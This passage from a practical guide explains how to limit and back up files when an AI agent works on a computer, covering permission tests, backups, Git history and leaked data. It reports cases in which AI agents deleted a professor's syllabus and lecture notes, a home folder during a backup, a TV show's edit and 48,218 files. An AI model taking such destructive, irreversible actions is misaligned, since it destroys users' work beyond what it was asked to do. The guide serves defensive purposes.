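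The accountant can run the basic test without an agent, by using an ordinary text editor from the second account to open test.txt in the Invoices folder and try to save a change. The accountant then asks the agent to make the same change, and then to change a file in the main account's Documents folder, which the agent should not be able to open.

### Backups and version history

None of these limits can protect a file that the agent has to edit. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026), the files were recovered from Dropbox, an online storage service. A read-only folder would have prevented the loss, but also the renumbering.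 If Claude had worked on a copy, it could have renumbered the pages without putting the originals at risk.

A backup helps only if it survives the accident. An agent that runs under the user's account can usually write to a backup folder on the same computer or on a connected drive, so the user should disconnect the drive or keep the backup with a service that stores earlier versions. The user should also make the backup personally rather than have the agent do it. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 5 deleted a home folder while carrying out a routine backup.

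Many people find out whether a backup works only when they need it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped months of work on a finished season. A loss that large suggests that there was no usable backup. To test a backup, the user can restore one file to a different folder and open it. Restoring a backup doesn't recover work done after it was made, so the best time to make one is just before the agent starts.

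It is uncertain how much backups help. In their study of public reports, Zhong and colleagues did not compare users who had backups with users who didn't.

### Git as a safety net

Git can keep versions of ordinary documents as well as code. It saves only the changes a user has committed, or recorded as a version, so an agent can permanently destroy uncommitted work. Git also cannot restore files that the user has set it to ignore, such as credential files.

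The agent could also delete the history, because Git normally keeps it inside the project folder. SC Media UK reports that the history was unrecoverable in the case of the 48,218 deleted files. If the user commits all the files and copies the history to another computer before the session, they can restore the project even if the agent destroys the whole folder. But the agent may be able to overwrite that copy too if it can use the user's saved login for the other computer.

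### After a leak

Neither Git nor a backup can make a leaked file secret again. If the agent has exposed a password or a key, the user can replace it, which makes the leaked one useless. The accountant can't replace customers' names, addresses and past payments, and can only protect them beforehand, by keeping the files out of the agent's reach or closing the channels through which they could leave.
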